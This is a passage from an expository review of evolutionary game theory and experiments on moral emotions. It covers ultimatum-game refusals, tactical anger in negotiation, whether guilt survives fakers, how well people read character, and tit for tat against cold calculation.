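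A small amount of clustering may not change what agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the stable type always defects until $\sigma$ exceeds one third. When $\sigma$ is one half, it cooperates a third of the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.56. In the hawk-dove game, even slight clustering has an effect. When $\sigma$ is one half, agents play hawk 22% of the time instead of 67% and earn 1.85 on average instead of 0.67. Visible hawks, by comparison, had lowered the average to 0.15.

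The partly Kantian agent is no gentler than a cold maximizer in a contest over a fixed sum. If both sides act alike, each gets half, whichever action they choose, so the moral part of the agent's preferences ranks all actions equally. Only a purely Kantian agent could behave differently there.

Where preferences are visible and similar agents tend to meet, Alger and Weibull found that the stable degree of altruism is above $\sigma$ when one side's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, and below $\sigma$ when it makes the other's less worthwhile. In a related model, adult siblings work to produce food and may share it after seeing how much each has. The stable degree of altruism in this model is lower in harsh conditions, even though sharing then saves more lives. People work harder in harsh conditions, so a slightly less altruistic sibling can count on being helped when his own work fails,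 and he does better than the rest.

Agents may also create such clustering by choosing whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete without partner choice, because preferences affect who deals with whom, and the resulting matches affect which preferences spread. In the hawk-dove game, a known hawk earns 4 from a cold maximizer that has to deal with it. If cold maximizers can pair up among themselves, they earn 0.67 each, and the hawks are left with one another and lose 1 in every meeting. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators who could always find each other would earn 2 however rare they were, while cold maximizers would still earn 1.

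## Whether anger and refusal pay in bargaining

Bargaining experiments give some idea of what a readiness to refuse is worth. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results on the ultimatum game from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. They refused less often when offered a larger share or when there was more money to divide, so people seem to weigh their anger against the money they would lose by refusing. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, notes that most responders turn down offers of 20% or less.

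In a related experiment, the dictator game, the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives. Christoph Engel found in a 2011 meta-analysis that people in this game give away 28% on average. The power to refuse therefore seems to raise offers by about 12 percentage points. Responders lose the money they refuse, but if the refused offers averaged 20% of the total, responders still took home about 37% on average.

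However, refusing did not benefit the refusers themselves. In most of these experiments, proposers know nothing about the responder's past, so a responder who accepted everything would have received the full 40% on average. Selection should therefore remove refusers whom nobody can recognize. Evolutionary theorists have offered two kinds of explanation for why it has not.

### Refusal as a reputation

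*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) starts with a simplified game in which a proposer can make only a high or a low offer, say 40 or 10 euros out of 100. Everyone plays proposer and responder equally often. Fair players offer 40 and refuse 10, soft players offer 40 but would accept 10, and selfish players offer 10 and accept it.

Suppose first that nobody knows how anyone else has behaved. Fair and soft players both offer 40, so they earn the same when they play only each other, and soft players can become common by chance. Selfish players then do well by offering soft players 10, and eventually take over.

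Now suppose people sometimes learn who accepts low offers, so that soft and selfish responders get 35 euros on average from people who would otherwise have offered 40. In a fair population, a fair player earns 100 euros from one game in each role, while a soft player earns 95. Selection now removes soft players before selfish ones can exploit them. When only fair and selfish players compete, the fair ones win if they start with more than 35% of the population.

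Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could make any offer and set any refusal threshold. Without information about the past, offers and thresholds fell almost to zero. As more players learned of each accepted offer, both rose towards an even split. In this model, refusing a low offer is useful because other players may learn of it if the responder accepts.

The even split arises partly because Nowak and colleagues excluded players who demanded more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Without this restriction, they explain, proposers with full information would end up offering nearly everything. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, dropped the restriction and let proposers learn a responder's threshold with a fixed probability. Average thresholds rose with this probability. Proposers who knew nothing about the responder they faced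 also made larger offers, because refusers had become common. Proposers did not have to learn thresholds often or perfectly for this to happen.

### Refusal as a mistake

The other explanation works even if nobody knows who will refuse a low offer. A responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, while a proposer who offers 1 euro to someone who would accept no less than 2 loses the 8 euros they could have kept. Selection therefore removes careless proposers faster than careless responders. Proposers then learn to avoid low offers, and once low offers are rare, being ready to refuse them costs responders almost nothing.

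Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, modelled the ultimatum game with a sum of 40 units. Players gradually adopted strategies that earned more, but some mistakenly learned behaviour suited to another game. When both sides made such mistakes equally often, proposers usually ended up offering 7 units. The offer rose to 9, a little over 20%, when responders erred ten times as often as proposers, and fell to 1 when they erred a hundredth as often. Gale and colleagues expected responders to err more because they have less at stake. They cautioned against giving much weight to the 20% figure and expected random shocks to produce the selfish outcome in the "ultralong run".

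Simulations by Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, produced results closer to what people do. The 100 players tended to copy those who earned more, but chance also affected whom they copied, and some switched to a random strategy. Over a range of settings, average offers were 30% to 50% of the money, and average acceptance thresholds were 25% to 40%.

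Akdeniz and van Veelen object that these results come mostly from the way mutation produces new strategies. In both models, a mutant's threshold can be anything from zero to the whole sum, so it averages about half. Selection favours thresholds near zero, but mutation keeps pushing them up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small changes in either direction, offers and thresholds fell. The model of Gale and colleagues then needed a mutation rate of 0.75 to reach the levels it had originally reached with 0.15.

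Weaker selection can also raise the averages, but this means little, since chance alone would bring them to half. With very weak selection and rare mutations, nearly all the simulated players behave alike at any given time, and their offers hardly depend on what responders would refuse. In real societies, people differ, and proposers take likely refusals into account.

High mutation rates are not a decisive objection because, as Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge, sexual reproduction could maintain as much variety with fewer mutations. Their better evidence is how refusal thresholds vary between people. If refusing can only lose money, a threshold of zero should be the most common, and higher thresholds should be steadily rarer. In eight experiments they pooled, more people had thresholds between 25% and 50% than below 25%. In other experiments, people refused some low but positive offers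 more often than they accepted them, whereas selfish people who made random mistakes would accept any positive offer more than half the time.

Rand and colleagues, by contrast, take their own simulations as evidence that selection itself favoured fairness, because the most common strategy combined a generous offer with an acceptance threshold above zero unless selection was strong. They also found that the few published distributions of thresholds were inconsistent with one another. The pooled data suggest that error is not the whole explanation, but error could still support commitment by keeping some refusers in the population.

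| Model | If nobody knows the responder's record | If proposers can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowak and colleagues | Offers and thresholds near zero | Both approach an even split |
| Gale and colleagues | Offers of about 20%, almost no refusals | Not modelled |
| Rand and colleagues | Offers of 30–50%, thresholds of 25–40% | Not modelled |

A disposition to refuse low offers that evolved where other people would find out would not disappear in the laboratory. The fact that people refuse low offers in anonymous experiments therefore does not by itself favour the models based on error. Gale and colleagues themselves suggest that participants bring habits from everyday bargaining, where a refusal can maintain a reputation for toughness.

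In 2003, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher compared bargaining with and without a record of what the responder had previously accepted or refused. Responders set higher minimum acceptable offers when proposers could see the record, so some were deliberately building a reputation. Without the record, these minimums were lower but still above zero. Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues found in 2018 that people looking at photographs could guess better than chance who had refused an unfair offer, so even strangers may have some idea of who will refuse one.

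People also respond to who is to blame for a low offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a general dislike of unequal shares cannot explain why responders refuse fewer low offers from a computer, or why they are more forgiving when the proposer had no fairer option. Anger meant to influence proposers would explain both patterns, since it is useless against someone who could not have acted otherwise. Similarly, in the model in *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007), where agents had to bring the same preferences to ultimatum and dictator games, a strong preference for reciprocity evolved, with little interest in equal shares as such.

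### Anger in negotiations

In the ultimatum game, a responder can only accept or reject an offer. Psychologists have also studied longer negotiations in which one side expresses anger. In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) had participants bargain by computer with an opponent who seemed angry, happy or neither.

The first experiment, detailed in van Kleef's *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), involved 128 students in Amsterdam. Each played a seller negotiating the price, warranty and service contract for a consignment of mobile phones. The buyer was a computer program, although the students believed it was another participant. After the first, third and fifth rounds, they read a message conveying the buyer's mood, next intended offer and reasons for it.

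The program made the same offers whatever its supposed mood. Its first offer was worth 110 points to the seller, out of a possible 760, and its sixth was worth 285. The students still conceded more to an angry buyer than to a happy one. A second experiment indicated that people used the other side's anger to judge how much it would concede, and adjusted their demands accordingly. The effect disappeared when the other side made large concessions, presumably because its offers then showed that it could concede more.

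Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens reported in 2006 that anger won concessions in face-to-face negotiations as well, but only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. A seller with another buyer waiting has little reason to give in to an angry one. Van Kleef, De Dreu and colleagues similarly found, in *Power and emotion in negotiation* (2006), that weaker negotiators conceded more to an angry opponent, while stronger ones were largely unaffected.

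In 2014, Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. Proposers in an ultimatum game read a responder's demand and watched a clip of an angry or a neutral face. The angry face led proposers to offer more when the responder demanded 70% of the money, but made no difference when the responder demanded half. One would expect this if anger works as a commitment. Most people would believe that someone might refuse less than half, but a threat to refuse anything under 70% is harder to believe on its own.

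These experiments measure the effect of appearing angry, and the buyer in the first was a program that felt no anger. They show how much a bargainer can gain by appearing angry when others believe it, but not whether people who really are short-tempered end up better off.

The broader evidence is that anger wins concessions but damages the relationship. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) combined 185 effects from 67 papers with a total of 15,462 participants. People who faced anger conceded more and did more to solve the problem. But they became less helpful, found the situation less fair, and thought worse of the angry person's attitude and competence. The size of these effects varied with culture and the two sides' relative power.

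### How anger backfires

Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) noticed that participants in the best-known experiments could not walk away without a deal. When Yip and Schweinsberg allowed this, people were more likely to leave an angry opponent. Even a modest increase in failed deals can cancel the benefit of anger. If anger raises a negotiator's share from 40 to 50 euros out of 100, it is profitable only if it ruins fewer than one in five of the deals that would otherwise have gone through.

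The effect of anger also depends on what it is about. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that people conceded more when the other side was angry about an offer, but less when the anger was aimed at them personally. Harinck and Van Kleef (2012) found that anger was useful only in disputes about interests and provoked retaliation in disputes about values. A person who would take less money to keep a customer may refuse to give up a principle for any amount of money, so a threat to walk away would have little effect.

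Agreements can also fail after both sides have signed them. Jang and Bottom (2022), in *Tactical anger in negotiation*, point out that angry messages from a computer cannot show what happens to people who use anger as a tactic. In one of their five studies, pairs of people negotiated and then had to carry out their agreement. Expressed anger generally reduced trust and made the deals go worse. For example, a builder who has accepted a low price from an angry client can still use cheaper materials.

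A cold maximizer might try to get the benefits of anger by faking it. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef tested this in 2013 by comparing two ways of acting angry. People who only put on an angry expression faced higher demands than people who showed no emotion, because their opponents trusted them less. People who made themselves feel something like anger faced lower demands, because they seemed tough. Acting angry therefore helped only the negotiators who became somewhat angry.

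Faking anger also has drawbacks for the faker. Across three studies, *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* found that people who faked anger felt guilty and thought less of themselves afterwards. In five studies, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom's *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* found that negotiators who used anger as a tactic felt guiltier and believed the other side trusted them less. Guilt would not deter an agent that does not feel it, but that agent would still have to fake anger convincingly, and these experiments do not establish how hard that would be for someone with enough practice.

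### Counting the cost of retaliation

An angry person who fails to deter others may go on to punish them, which can be expensive. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) measured the cost in *Winners don't punish*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players were 104 college students from the Boston area, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008). In some games, they could only cooperate or defect. In others, they could also pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. Defecting gained a player 1 unit and took 1 from the partner.

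The option to punish made people cooperate more, but average earnings did not rise, because the cost of punishment used up the gain. The students who earned most also punished least. Bad luck could explain part of this pattern, since someone who meets many defectors earns less and has more reason to punish. But when a partner defected, successful students tended to defect in return, as in the strategy tit for tat, while unsuccessful ones paid to punish.

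*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that the design made this result almost inevitable. With only two players, either can punish the other by defecting at no extra cost, so costly punishment adds little. In a larger group, a player who stops cooperating hurts everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. Costly punishment then has an advantage because it can target only the cheater.

Another reply is that a count of punishments doesn't capture successful deterrence. Suppose two people are equally vengeful, but only the first has a partner who knows it. That partner cooperates, so the first person earns a lot and never punishes. The second person's partner defects and gets punished, which lowers both their earnings. An observer would conclude that winners don't punish, even though the first person did well because of a readiness to punish. To separate the effect of this readiness from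 the effect of punishing, an experiment would have to measure people's readiness to punish beforehand and let some partners know about it.

This reply defends the claim that a vengeful disposition can be profitable, but punishers still lose just as much each time they punish. People also don't always submit when punished. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players, who could punish more effectively, with weak ones. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well did not make them any more likely to do so. In some conditions, punishment made the punished player more likely to both defect and strike back.

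Many people seem to avoid these costs by not punishing at all. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, observed 2,010 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States across six games. The most common strategy was never to punish. Those who did punish made choices more consistent with wanting to even out earnings than with wanting to reform cheats. Deterrence could still have given punishers an evolutionary advantage, since an angry person can deter others without intending to. But these results count against the idea that competition has made vengefulness equally strong in everyone.

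Readiness to punish also depends on whether the other person could leave. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, a 2022 study, 1,039 people in the United States and Japan played a trust game in which they could pay to punish their partner. When the partner returned only 20% of the money, 44% paid to punish, compared with 12% when the partner returned half. Those who thought that people around them could easily find new partners punished less and returned money more generously themselves. This fits the view that toughness helps in bargaining with a fixed partner, while reliability helps when people compete to be chosen.

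### When an angry disposition is profitable

A small calculation brings these conditions together. Suppose two people are dividing 100 euros. A calm person would get $c$ euros. An angry person gets $a$ euros if the other side believes that she will refuse anything less. If it doesn't believe her, it makes her the offer it would make a calm person. She refuses and falls back on her best alternative, worth $b$. When the other side believes her with probability $r$, her temper is profitable if

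$$ra + (1-r)b > c, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

| Calm person gets | Angry person gets if believed | Her alternative | How often others must believe her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 | More than 25% of the time |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | More than 14% of the time |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | More than 80% of the time |

Anger is therefore much better at preventing very low offers than at improving decent ones. Where people already offer strangers 40%, someone who insists on half benefits only if almost everyone knows it. Someone who would refuse only offers as low as 10% rarely has to refuse any.

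If anger also damages trust, it has to be believed even more often to be profitable. Suppose the other side resents the deal and carries it out so badly that the angry person loses 10 euros. In the first row, she then ends up with 30 euros and has to be believed a third of the time. In the third row, she ends up with 40, the same as a calm person, so her anger cannot be profitable even if everyone believes her.

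The calculation also assumes that the other side has no better deal elsewhere. If the other side can make 70 euros from someone else, she can get at most 30, however angry she is.

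## Whether guilt survives fakers

Other people can respond to guilt, as to anger, only if they see signs of it, and signs can mislead. In the trust game, a faker keeps all 6 euros, while a trustee who really is prone to guilt keeps 2. So once people trust those who seem guilt-prone, selection should favour agents that seem guilt-prone but cheat.

How serious this problem is depends on whether guilt acts before or after a wrong. The prospect of guilt can stop people from cheating in the first place, as in Frank's theory. Guilt can also lead people to apologize, make amends or accept punishment after they have done wrong. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor 2016) gives the example of Bob, who makes cupcakes for Allison and receives one a day as pay. One Friday he steals an extra cupcake, and to keep his job he offers to clean the entire factory. The cleaning would not be worth it if he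 meant to steal again the next day, since he would gain only one more cupcake. It is worth it if he means to stay honest and keep the job for life, so Allison has reason to believe him.

Someone who fakes the first kind of guilt has to deceive a partner only once and can then leave with the money, whereas faking remorse means convincing the same partner again after every offence.

### A model of guilty apology

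In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) modelled guilt of the second kind. Two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each round the game continues with probability $n$, so it lasts 20 rounds on average if $n$ is 0.95. In every round, each player has a small probability $a$ of doing the opposite of what it intended.

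These accidents are a problem for players who retaliate. A "grim" retaliator cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. If two of them meet and each makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, there is a one-in-three chance that an accident will end their cooperation within 20 rounds.

A guilt-prone player behaves like a grim retaliator, except that it apologizes whenever it defects and forgives a partner whose apology it believes. Its rivals are grim retaliators, unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and fakers, who always try to defect and apologize each time they do. A guilt-prone player always believes another guilt-prone player's apology, but believes each apology from a faker with probability $p$. After the first one it doesn't believe, it defects for good. Each apology reduces the apologizer's payoff by $c$.

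Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds on average, players make mistakes in 1% of rounds, and fake apologies work 95% of the time. Rosenstock and O'Connor's formulas then give these expected totals per game.

| Player facing a guilt-prone partner | Earns if apologies are free | Earns if an apology costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-prone player | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Faker | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 33.5 | 33.5 |
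| Unconditional defector | 22.2 | 22.2 |

A guilt-prone partner trusts the faker for about ten of the 20 rounds. The faker earns about 3 points in each of those rounds and 1 in each of the rest, slightly more in total than a guilt-prone player earns with another guilt-prone player. Deducting 0.1 points for each apology reverses this. The faker apologizes in almost every round and loses about 2 points, while the guilt-prone player rarely has anything to apologize for and loses only 0.02. Unconditional cooperators do badly because they never apologize. After their first accidental defection, their partner defects for good while they go on cooperating.

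With these payoffs, guilt-prone players are stable against rare fakers if

$$1 + c > \frac{2(1-n)}{1-nq}, \qquad q = p + a(1-p)$$

where $q$ is the probability that a partner who trusts the faker in one round will still do so in the next. The table shows how much an apology must cost for guilt to be stable against fakers, again with mistakes in 1% of rounds.

| Average length of game | Fakes work 90% of the time | 95% | 99% | Always |
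|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 20 rounds | 0 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 100 rounds | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

If fake apologies always work, guilt can survive only if apologizing lowers a player's payoff by more than 1, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. But if players see through even one fake in 20, a long game gives them enough chances to catch the faker, and guilt can survive even when apologizing lowers the payoff little or not at all.

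The fakers in this model are unsophisticated, because they keep making costly apologies after their partner has stopped believing them. If they stopped at that point, the required cost in the 20-round game would double from 0.03 to 0.06.

The model does not include a cold maximizer, which would be a harder rival. In the 20-round game with a cost of 0.1, the most profitable way to treat a guilt-prone partner is to cooperate and apologize for accidents, so a patient cold maximizer would do the same. If its apologies worked 95% of the time, it would earn about 39.6, compared with 39.8 for a player whose guilt is real. The model therefore explains how apologetic behaviour can survive fakers, but guilt itself has only a slight advantage over good calculation in this game.

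### How much should an apology cost?

A disposition can be stable once it is common but still be unlikely to become common. To measure how often guilt-prone players would take over, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, starting from random mixtures of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and defectors. The populations ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting. Fakers never took over because, once there was nobody left to fool, defectors did better by not giving up any payoff to apologize.

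When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt-prone agents won most often if apologizing reduced an agent's payoff by 0.4. At a 90% success rate, the best reduction for them was 0.2. At lower success rates, any reduction made them less likely to win.

Pitting guilt-prone players against one rival at a time shows why. The next table gives the share of the population that must be guilt-prone for guilt to spread in the 20-round game in which fakes work 95% of the time.

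| Cost of an apology | If all the others are fakers | If all the others are defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guilt never spreads | 5% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 33% |
| 1 | Any share | 53% |

A higher apology cost protects guilt-prone players from fakers but makes it harder for guilt-prone players to spread among defectors. This trade-off is partly an artifact of the model, in which guilt-prone players bear the cost of apologizing even when they defect in retaliation. Stability against a few fakers may also offer little protection. In the table, guilt has this stability at an apology cost of 0.1, but it would collapse if fakers somehow came to make up 15% of the population.

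Guilt did better in the simulations when fakers lost more by apologizing than the guilty did. This could happen if people demand larger amends from someone who seems insincere. Adding grim retaliators, who hurt fakers and defectors most, helped guilt when players lost little by apologizing, but when they lost a lot, grim retaliation often won instead. The guilt-prone players both apologize and forgive, and their strategy needs both habits to succeed, but Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that their model does not explain how the two came to go together.

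### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

An agent that feels guilty about cheating a cheater is easy to exploit. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) compared agents with non-social guilt, who feel guilty whenever they defect, with agents with social guilt, who feel guilty only if their partner feels guilty too.

The agents play ten rounds without making mistakes. In one version, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Both kinds of guilt-prone agent start by defecting. If they then feel guilty, they lose $\gamma$ from their payoff and cooperate from the next round on. Agents with social guilt also give up $\gamma_s$ to find out how their partner feels.

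Suppose first that an agent can find out whether its partner feels guilt without reducing its own payoff. Two agents with social guilt both defect in the first round, feel guilty and cooperate in the other nine, so each earns $9 - \gamma$. Against a defector who feels no guilt, an agent with social guilt keeps defecting and loses nothing. An agent with non-social guilt cooperates with that defector nine times and loses $9 + \gamma$, while the defector gains 18.

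In a well-mixed population, where everyone plays with everyone else, non-social guilt therefore never took hold. Social guilt did if reading the partner was cheap enough. When agents with social guilt and unfeeling defectors are equally common, the guilty ones earn more if

$$\gamma + 11\gamma_s < 9$$

So if reading a partner lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, guilt must lower it by less than 3.5. But guilt is too mild if it lowers the payoff by less than the 1 that an agent gives up by cooperating, because an agent that feels guilty and keeps defecting then does better than one that reforms. Social guilt was most common when guilt lowered the payoff by about as much as cooperating did.

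Even then, agents with non-social guilt can displace those with social guilt, because they give up no payoff to read their partners. Defectors then exploit the agents with non-social guilt, and social guilt can return.

Guilt did much better when agents played only with their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8, as long as reading a partner cost no more than 0.1. Non-social guilt did best in networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few. In those networks, non-social guilt became common at every cost tested if cooperating gave the partner 4 instead of 2. Cooperating agents can form clusters in such networks, and defectors can play only with those at the edge.

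However, none of these agents can show guilt without losing payoff. The closest to a faker is an agent that feels guilty and keeps defecting, but it loses $\gamma$ every time. An agent that could show guilt without this loss would earn 18 from a partner with social guilt, twice the most that two such partners could earn from each other. The results are therefore evidence about whose feelings an agent should take into account, but much weaker evidence about whether guilt would survive skilled fakers.

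There is some evidence for the assumption that guilty people reform. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which uncooperative players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more after the experimenters made them feel guilty. Whether others can tell guilty people from those who only say they are sorry is a separate question.

### How well people read character

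In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell who will cheat them. Groups of three strangers talked for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with one another, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. The 99 participants still predicted one another's choices better than chance.

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments. Participants predicted their partners' choices no better than chance in the first experiment, but better than chance in the other two. Sparks and colleagues then combined these results with those of the original experiment and two replications by other researchers. Across all six, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected. If half the players cooperate and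 people misjudge both types equally often, this means people are right about 60% of the time.

An accuracy of 60% may not be enough, because constrained maximizers needed at least two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma above. They needed only 56% when cooperating gave the other player 5 instead of 2. So people seem to read strangers well enough to profit from trust when the gain is large, but not when it is small. They could improve their odds by dealing only with partners they feel sure about. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people were more confident when they were right, which must be true for honest people to find one another in Frank's model.

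These experiments may also measure how well people detect lies rather than how well they read character. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* points out that if people can discuss the game beforehand and say how they will play, they have to judge whether their partner is lying. In that paper's experiment, nobody knew during the conversation that a game would follow, and people failed to pick out the defectors. This suggests that people in the other experiments detected what their partner was planning at the time. Frank's theory requires signs of a lasting disposition, which should be visible in small talk too.

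People seem to learn very little from photographs about who will cooperate. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, showed 300 people photographs of players from an earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each person judged 20 faces, knowing that half were cooperators, and earned money for correct answers. They were right 50.8% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. But the players had posed with neutral expressions, so this is weak evidence about emotions, which may show only when someone moves, speaks or comes under pressure.

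A second experiment did use moments of pressure. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed 94 players for a few seconds just before they chose whether to share money or try to take it all. Other people then guessed what each player had done. One group saw the video, another saw a still photograph, and a third was told only the player's gender. Those who saw a photograph did no better than those who knew only the gender, and those who saw the video did no better than those who saw a photograph. Women had cooperated 86% of the time and men 61%, so people could have done better than chance by using gender alone.

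People guessed more accurately about a second round when they learned what had happened in the first. Schniter and Shields relate this to Richard Dawkins's thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others with green beards. The gene's strategy fails once selfish individuals can grow green beards too. A record of cooperation is a more reliable sign, because a faker has to cooperate to get one.

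### What could keep fakers a minority

In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, fakers never become a stable minority. As they spread, they meet one another more often and earn less, but this doesn't keep guilt in the population because guilt-prone players lose even more. In the 20-round game with free apologies, a faker earns 40.4 from a guilt-prone partner and 20.2 from another faker, while a guilt-prone player earns 39.8 from its own kind and only 10.1 from a faker.

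Fakers can remain a minority if people become more suspicious as fakers become more common. In Frank's mixed equilibrium, for example, honest people take the trouble to inspect partners only when there are enough cheats to make it worthwhile. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that the same reasoning applies to cheats. If losses to cheats lead people to put more effort into scrutiny, the gains from cheating should lead cheats to put more effort into deception. This contest could end with either side ahead, or with neither.

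Fakers would also stay rare if they lost more by faking than they gained. O'Connor (2019) argues in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that guilt is not especially hard to fake because, unlike anger or fear, it has no typical facial expression or posture. She therefore doubts that guilt evolved only as a signal and gives more weight to the sacrifices guilty people make, such as paying compensation. Her work with Rosenstock suggests that these sacrifices can be much smaller if people can recognize sincere guilt even slightly.

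Records of past behaviour and amends that require a sacrifice both work best when people will deal with each other again. In a single encounter between strangers, a faker doesn't have to apologize, and the stranger may know nothing about the faker's past. The stranger's only remaining protection is the ability to read character, and people seem to have only a modest ability to do that. Frank introduced guilt to explain honesty in such encounters, but they are where the case that guilt could survive fakers is weakest.

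### Guilt or shame?

A different objection is that these models may not be about guilt. The philosopher Kurth, in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, raises this objection against Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem, who argue that guilt could evolve because onlookers feel the guilty person's pain and become more forgiving. Kurth replies that their account would explain shame just as well, and extends the criticism to Frank's theory.

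Psychologists used to hold that guilt concerns a particular act and leads people to repair the damage, while shame concerns the whole person and leads them to hide or lash out. Kurth points out that much of this research used a questionnaire that described guilt in terms of helpful behaviour and shame in terms of harmful behaviour, so the conclusion was partly built into the questionnaire. Studies using other methods found much less difference, and in some, shame was more helpful than guilt.

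The evidence that remorse earns forgiveness is similarly ambiguous. In some experiments with mock juries, the defendant had downcast eyes and a trembling voice, or sobbed. Kurth thinks this looks more like shame than guilt, because shame has a recognizable bodily display. He suggests that shame evolved from the submissive behaviour of other primates, whereas people may learn guilt from their culture.

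If Kurth is right, Rosenstock and O'Connor's title overstates their result. Their equations describe an agent that apologizes, gives up some payoff and cooperates again, and shame could produce the same behaviour. The distinction between guilt and shame matters for the history of human emotions but much less for whether such a disposition can survive competition. Rosenstock and O'Connor observe that the equations apply whether people inherit the disposition or learn it. Shame might even do better against fakers if its display is harder to imitate, because fewer fake apologies would work.

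## Whether simple reciprocal rules beat calculation in repeated play

A patient cold maximizer also retaliates and keeps its word when that raises its long-run payoff, so cooperation in a repeated game does not show that either player is committed. A simple rule that does well in such a game may just produce the same moves as good calculation.

### When a cold maximizer cooperates

Much of the research on repeated play uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose that after each round there is a chance $w$ of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates gets 3 a round, or $3/(1-w)$ in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 a round after that. Cooperating is at least as profitable if

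$$\frac{3}{1-w} \geq 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \quad \text{or} \quad w \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

A more forgiving partner gives a cold maximizer less reason to cooperate. The rule called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player can defect against it once, cooperate during the single round of punishment and so return to mutual cooperation. This replaces payoffs of 3 and 3 with 5 and 0, so steady cooperation is at least as good only if $3 + 3w \geq 5$, or $w \geq 2/3$. If $w$ is 0.9, a cold maximizer can expect a total of 30 from always cooperating, about 26 from defecting every other round and 14 from always defecting.

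A cold maximizer will therefore behave like a committed cooperator until the threat of retaliation disappears, as it does in a round that both players know to be the last. By backward induction, two cold maximizers who know they will play exactly ten rounds defect in all of them and get 10 each, whereas two players known to cooperate with anyone who does the same get 30 each. The threat is also absent when players meet only once.

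Hidden defections also separate the two kinds of agent. If the partner notices each defection with probability $d$, and defects for good after noticing one, a cold maximizer stays honest only if

$$d \geq \frac{1-w}{w}$$

With $w$ at 0.9, it cheats if the partner would notice fewer than one defection in nine.

### Tit for tat and more forgiving rules

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit for tat famous with two computer tournaments, whose results he published in 1980. In the first, 14 programs and one that moved at random played each other in games of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, the shortest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It averaged 504 points a game. Steady cooperation between two players would have earned each of them 600. After publishing the result, Axelrod invited new entries and received 62, and tit for tat won again.

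In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Several of the others occasionally defected to test whether their partner would retaliate, and the retaliation they set off lost them more points than the defections had gained. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a single game, but it won the tournament because it scored well with many partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another.

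The tournaments were a poor test of whether simple rules beat calculation. A cold maximizer that knew which program it was facing could have scored at least as well as tit for tat against every entrant, because it could have played tit for tat. The elaborate programs lost because they misjudged their opponents. The ranking also depended on who had entered. Axelrod worked out that a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where some programs exploited its delay in retaliating and it came 24th.

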